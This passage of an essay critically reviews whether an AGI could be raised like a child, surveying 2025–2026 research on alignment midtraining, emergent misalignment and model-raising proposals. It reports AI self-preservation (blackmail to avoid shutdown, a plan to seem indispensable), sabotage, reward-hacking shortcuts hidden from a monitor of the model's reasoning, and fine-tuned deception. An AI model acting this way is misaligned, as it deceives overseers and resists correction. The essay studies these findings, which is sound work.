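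Viteri answered that AlphaZero is less of an AI than GPT-4 because it would be helpless in most environments. He expected competition to favour minds that communicate well, and expected those minds to be more sociable. Byrnes replied that he had known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who communicated at least as much as anyone else. He also thought Viteri was now defending one class of algorithms, those trained to predict, which doesn't include children. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, whereas a program trained to predict a household's conversation says it when other people probably would. If its makers gave it its own hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help with the predictions. Byrnes also brought up a case similar to Yudkowsky's creole example, Nicaraguan Sign Language, which its first users invented with no language to copy.

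They never agreed. Viteri thought that networks might invent a language too, if they had to deal with one another in a shared environment. He conceded that "the programmer needs to put something in" and added a passage to his post saying so, but he maintained that this input could be quite light, shaping how the AI interacts with its surroundings without spelling out right and wrong. He had therefore accepted Miles's third premise, but they still disagreed about how much the programmer has to supply.

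### Gopnik on caring for the next generation

Gopnik's view seems to directly contradict the video. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she makes the same comparison as Griffiths. She adds that each generation has to pass on its values while leaving its children free to change or reject them, which parents, grandparents, teachers and other carers somehow manage to do.

Her explanation of how they manage it depends on children being able to work out what other people think and want, and on adults having an intuitive grasp of how to teach. She adds that humans evolved a wider array of caregivers than other primates, and exceptionally needy young. So she assumes evolved children, as Miles does, and evolved carers as well. Her account explains why care works among humans, but it gives no reason to expect care to work on a machine that lacks what children bring to it.

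She disagrees with much alignment research about what the aim should be. She doesn't want "robot Stepford Wives" that suppress their own goals, and she counts it as a success when children invent new values for new circumstances. This has served the human community well, "at least, so far". But when children reject their parents' values, the values they replace them with are still human, and a machine's might not be.

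*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting" for AGI, based on love, reason and respect. Developers would discuss updates with the AGI and would not announce plans to shut it down. The paper rejects permissive parenting because a badly supervised AGI could do serious damage if it gained control of safety-critical systems. Its advice comes from work on human children, who already care how people treat them.

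### What human families can show

Much of the genetic evidence that parents have little lasting influence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, while both kinds usually share a home. Suppose, using invented figures, that scores on a measure of adult personality correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. The standard calculation doubles the difference and attributes 0.4 of the variation to genes. It attributes 0.1, the rest of the identical twins' correlation, to the shared home, and the remaining 0.5 to everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

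Gopnik objected to this way of thinking in a *Conversations with Tyler* interview, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). She argued that good care gives children the security to try different things, so it may make siblings less alike. In the example, that influence would be part of the 0.5, and a researcher who looked only at the 0.1 would conclude that parents hardly matter. She compared a caring home to a protected garden, where a wider variety of plants can grow, and said that she and her five siblings turned out very differently. One family isn't enough to prove her hypothesis, but she is right that the calculation would miss such an effect. Her hypothesis doesn't help someone who wants to raise an AGI to have particular values, though, because if it is true, good parenting makes the results harder to predict.

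She also described a genetic disorder that prevents children from metabolising a substance in food and causes intellectual disability. Children who are diagnosed at birth and avoid the substance are fine. The disability depends entirely on the gene and also entirely on the diet, so it makes no sense to ask how much each contributes. The same may be true of instincts and experience in Byrnes's formula. Its plus sign suggests that plenty of good experience could make up for missing instincts. Multiplication would be closer to what he means, since the result is zero if either factor is zero.

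Twin results also depend on the conditions people live in. Gopnik cited work by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who found that twins resembled each other more in well-off families than in poor ones, where small differences in circumstances can change the course of a life. She also gave the example of smoking. When cigarettes were easy to get, genes explained relatively little about who smoked. As restrictions grew, the remaining smokers were mostly people with a strong tendency to smoke, and the genetic contribution seemed to rise. An AGI's childhood would be outside the conditions covered by any such study.

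Byrnes makes an exception for abuse and severe neglect, and mentions feral children and Romania's orphanages. Many children who spent their early years in the worst of those orphanages, with very little individual care, had lasting difficulties with learning and relationships, even though they were born with the same social drives as anyone else. An AGI with a perfect copy of those drives might be damaged in a similar way if its developers gave it an inadequate childhood, and the six weeks of conversation would give them a commercial reason to do so.

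## Raising language models on human text

Miles made his video shortly before AI developers turned to language models. An untrained language model contains very little. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing, which includes more arguments, apologies and bedtime stories than any child could hear. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant.

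Pretraining on human text mostly affects premise 3 of the video's argument, that an AGI will have the structure children have only if people design it in or train it in. The premise is still true, since pretraining is training. But it seemed discouraging in 2017 because nobody knew how to write the code for compassion, and pretraining lets developers avoid that problem. People with the evolved drives wrote the text, so a model can learn a great deal about compassion from it without anyone finding the circuit in the hypothalamus.

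The moral concepts seem to come from the text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal representations before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained models already separated moral language from language about social norms, and fine-tuning modified this existing structure. Much of the recent research is about whether training on text can also make a model care about those concepts.

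### Imitating a trait and having it

Yudkowsky and Soares think training on human text can't make an AI's mind humanlike. In a footnote in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that language models learn by imitating people, but add that an AI "that imitates a drunk person doesn't thereby become drunk."

This is right about drunkenness, which is a condition of the body. An actor playing a drunk can still drive home, and a test of his reactions would show that he was sober. But a program that could imitate a grandmaster's chess in positions no grandmaster had ever seen would be good at chess. Kindness is somewhere in between. Someone who gets patient help from a model is better off whatever produced the patience, as long as it continues. The difference between real and imitated kindness would show when the model met a situation its examples didn't cover,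 or when it had more to gain by acting on some other motive.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built something close to that test. They invented a world of sea trade in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares the work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions price, or it can choose the cheapest crew. During midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 sample decisions in which the crew selected under the charter was also the cheapest.

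When following the charter conflicted with saving money, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

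The fall is weaker evidence of imitation without the trait than it seems. Every example that distinguished the two motives favoured the cheaper crew, and the other 98 per cent were neutral. A new human employee might have concluded from them that the charter was only for show. The opposite motive was fragile too. A model that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, but only 46 per cent after the same number of contrary examples. The researchers also ran most conditions only once.

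*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a fictional scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved considerably worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that it treated the scenario as the opening of a drama and fell back on what AIs do in fiction. Even after further training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Unlike a child, who doesn't become less kind when a teacher gets her name wrong, the model seems to have owed at least some of its good conduct to a character it could stop playing.

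### Changing what a model reads

If models learn how to behave from text, developers can try training them on better text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each of the 4,174 test questions described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers wrote extra training documents about the situations in some of the questions and held out the rest, to see whether the documents would also affect the models' answers to the held-out questions.

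| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. After all four models had received the same fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. This is some of the best evidence for teaching values early. It also suggests that giving a model good examples helps more than shielding it from bad ones, perhaps because many of the good documents showed an AI considering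 the wrong action and rejecting it.

The small model only had to pick one of two answers to each question, and the effect weakened when OpenAI tried the same documents under harder conditions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes giving about 230,000 of the documents to a model the size of o4-mini and then training it to reason about mathematics and code. The documents still made some difference on Tice's questions. On more realistic conversations, stories about bad AIs mostly improved behaviour as much as stories about good ones did, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a clear difference. A child whose behaviour improved equally after stories about good or bad people would not be learning values by example. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may just have made alignment more prominent to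 the model.

Anthropic got better results with richer material. Kutasov and colleagues trained on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of the character it wants Claude to have. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in a scenario where a model can avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an engineer's affair. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model with a reward function. The two companies' results don't really contradict each other, because OpenAI deliberately left safety training out of its experiment.

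Training on examples with reasons also worked better than training on examples alone. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave, misconduct in similar dilemmas fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a *user* facing a dilemma, worked about as well. Anthropic's tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct, but one would not expect these results from a system that could only copy the actions it was shown.

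The text a model has already been trained on can also change what it learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. This supports the video's first premise, that what a learner takes from an upbringing depends on the structure it already has. It offers less support for the video's pessimism, since the structure here came from a set of documents, not directly from evolution.

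Later training can undo earlier lessons, too. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models that had acquired compassion for animals in midtraining lost some of it when trained to be helpful, but kept it when trained to code. So a developer can't teach values once and assume they will last. The values may also not extend far beyond the behaviour demonstrated in training. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, although the model had read about all seven. Their largest model followed the missing clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read the charter. Parents would want a child to follow unrehearsed rules more reliably than that.

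### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team had fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then began deceiving people and giving malicious advice on matters unrelated to code, and sometimes praised the Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

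Evans's leading explanation, which he says is incomplete, is that the model is playing a character. Pretraining has taught it what sorts of people exist. An assistant who is decent except for sabotaging Python code would be very unusual, so fine-tuning pushes the model towards a more familiar type, someone who is generally bad. His team also produced the effect without any bad behaviour in the data. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical answers, on subjects such as favourite soups and composers, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then answered as Hitler, giving his name and his political views, which the team had kept out of the training data.

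This complicates both sides of the argument about the video. Unlike Yudkowsky's lizard, a language model has clearly learned something from human writing that turns small lessons into a whole, recognisably human character. But it responds far too strongly to those lessons, whereas a teenager who learns to cut corners at work doesn't usually become a fascist. In Byrnes's formula of social instincts plus life experience, human text seems to have supplied a partial substitute for the instincts, but developers don't know how that substitute will respond to a given experience.

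Mixing good training examples with the bad ones made the problem harder to detect. In one experiment, Evans's team combined ordinary recipes with seafood recipes that contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, such as freelancing, but when asked about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. It would have passed a safety test that never mentioned the sea. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about well-behaved AIs didn't protect it against emergent misalignment.

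Good lessons may spread in the same way. Evans told Qureshi that he would expect narrow training in ethical behaviour to generalise, and some work at OpenAI suggests that it does. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements across dozens of tests, including areas outside the training. The gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. But Evans points out that there are many ways to be bad, and developers want models to be good in one quite specific way, with extreme reliability. If a billion people use a model every month, misbehaviour in one case out of a thousand will affect many of them.

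### Proposals to raise a model from the start

Most of these experiments add a little material to an otherwise ordinary training process. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want to rewrite the whole of it. They complain that developers now build a model's abilities first and add values afterwards, like "putting lipstick on a pig", which is why users can so easily get round the values. Their alternative, model raising, has five ingredients:

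- A first-person perspective. The model would not read *Moby Dick* as a bare text, but as the experience of an "I" who says that today it is reading *Moby Dick*. A single "I" running through all the data is meant to connect the model's knowledge and skills to its values.
- Lived experience. Facts would arrive with a setting and a moral tone, so that a kind grandfather explains sustainable forestry in place of an encyclopaedia entry.
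- Social interaction. The "I" would take part in scripted conversations as a student, friend or relative. The model would still be predicting text, not talking to anybody.
- An ordered curriculum. Simple definitions of honesty would come first, then historical cases of corruption, then hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
- Early commitment to values, from the first piece of training text onwards.

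Nobody has yet raised a model this way, and Aydin and colleagues offer the ingredients as ideas to consider. The first three face the imitation problem again, since an "I" in a training text is another character for the model to predict. Aydin and colleagues reply that it makes no practical difference whether the result is a person or a stable simulation. That is reasonable if the simulation is stable, but Evans's results show that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a character. Their sample of social interaction, in which a grandfather explains that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you, is also a bit unfortunate, because a machine that cared only about its own toys could agree with him.

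The strongest evidence against the fifth ingredient comes from the experiment that otherwise best supports Aydin and colleagues. When Tice and colleagues added their good documents throughout training, the fine-tuned model made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time. When they added a tenth as much material, and only in the last 1 per cent of the model's pre-assistant training, the figure was 15.2 per cent. If an early start matters as much as the childhood analogy implies, the gap should have been larger. However, the test didn't measure how well the values resisted deliberate attempts to remove them, which is the main advantage Aydin and colleagues expect.

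Rewriting trillions of words would need an existing language model as a teacher. Aydin and colleagues think today's models are good enough for this, because a teacher working in a protected setting won't meet users who try to corrupt it. But a teacher's hidden faults might pass to its student through text that looks wholesome. Evans's team gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when the two models shared a base model, so a student built from scratch might be safer.

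Parents can't directly check which values a child has absorbed, and model raising has the same weakness. To address this, Drechsler and Plump propose writing some of the values in a form a computer can check, an approach they call Formal Raising. Each value becomes a property with a priority, and a program records which properties a proposed action would violate. To choose between two actions, the program starts at the highest priority and moves down until it finds a level at which one action has fewer violations, then chooses that action. Some properties can also be strict rules, and the program rejects an action that breaks one whenever an alternative breaks none.

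Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth violates protection of life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The actions differ at level 100, so the program chooses the lie without comparing them at level 50. This requires no exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports a tie, and a teacher could then turn the case into a new lesson.

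Drechsler and Plump have built the part that compares actions as a small C program, but they haven't used it to train a model. Somebody also has to tell the program whether an action endangers life or manipulates a user, which is usually the difficult part. Each property is either violated or not, so a moderate danger would count the same as certain death if both qualified as endangering life. Drechsler and Plump mention finer measures of risk as a possible extension. Formal Raising concedes quite a lot to Miles, because it requires people to specify values, which raising an AI like a child was supposed to make unnecessary.

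Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, accepts more of the video's argument than the other proposals do. He compares current practice to "trying to civilize an adult human who was raised by wolves", and wants an AGI to learn values in stages that match its growing abilities, as a child learns to control tantrums before facing harder choices. But he also wants to give it innate traits that make it teachable, and a design closer to an animal's, so that people and machines can understand each other. At most, he hopes for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

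The wolves are a poor comparison for a pretrained model, which has learned from human writing, including the worst of it, and already has moral concepts when fine-tuning begins. Minai's plan is untested and includes a drive for self-preservation, which he thinks any general intelligence will need. An AGI with that drive would have a reason to resist correction, so its other innate traits would have to be very good.

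In his book *Raising AI*, the linguist and computer scientist De Kai argues that AI copies the public as children copy their parents, so ordinary users are its parents and should set a good example, for instance by engaging with more varied content online. The review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* objects that children copy their classmates too, and that a parent is someone with responsibility for a child and control over its early surroundings. In the reviewer's analogy, the engineers who train a model are its parents and users are the neighbourhood, while research scientists, who decide what kinds of artificial mind are possible, are closer to evolution. This division of roles fits Miles's argument much better than De Kai's does, because it includes the work that has to happen before there is a child to raise.

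### A moral education for GPT-4o

*Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (Endo, 2025) tried a developmental method on a real model, though only in fine-tuning. Endo used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. A language model wrote moral dilemmas and answered them. Given a description of the stages, it then classified its answer by stage and wrote a new one as if from a higher stage. Endo trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the new answers, and then trained it to prefer them to the originals.

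A language model graded the trained model's answers at Stage 6, the highest, and developmental psychologists who looked over the results agreed. But Endo had trained the model on answers written to score well on that scale, so the high score is unsurprising. The paper also gives no sample sizes, and Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, not whether they act on it.

Endo gives one example from outside the lessons. He told both versions of the model to protect their own existence at any cost and asked how to eliminate human interference. The original proposed covert manipulation. The trained version's answer was an improvement, as it described coexistence and sharing knowledge. But it also included making sure people saw the model's existence as "natural and indispensable", which is still a plan to avoid being switched off.

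### When correction teaches concealment

Parents also correct their children, and a mistake at Google shows how correction can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

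If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. It was a small run that Google didn't use in any product.

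The comparison with parenting holds here, though in a way its supporters might not like. A father who loses his temper whenever his son admits to breaking something will soon hear fewer admissions, and may conclude that the boy has become more careful. But the boy has to want to avoid the shouting, and he may feel guilty enough to confess anyway, whereas the model needed no wish to deceive anyone. Training strengthened whatever reasoning avoided the penalty, including reasoning that didn't mention the shortcut. Scolding had much the same result in the toy-counting robot's household, and concealment was already on Armstrong's list in 2012. Google now gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
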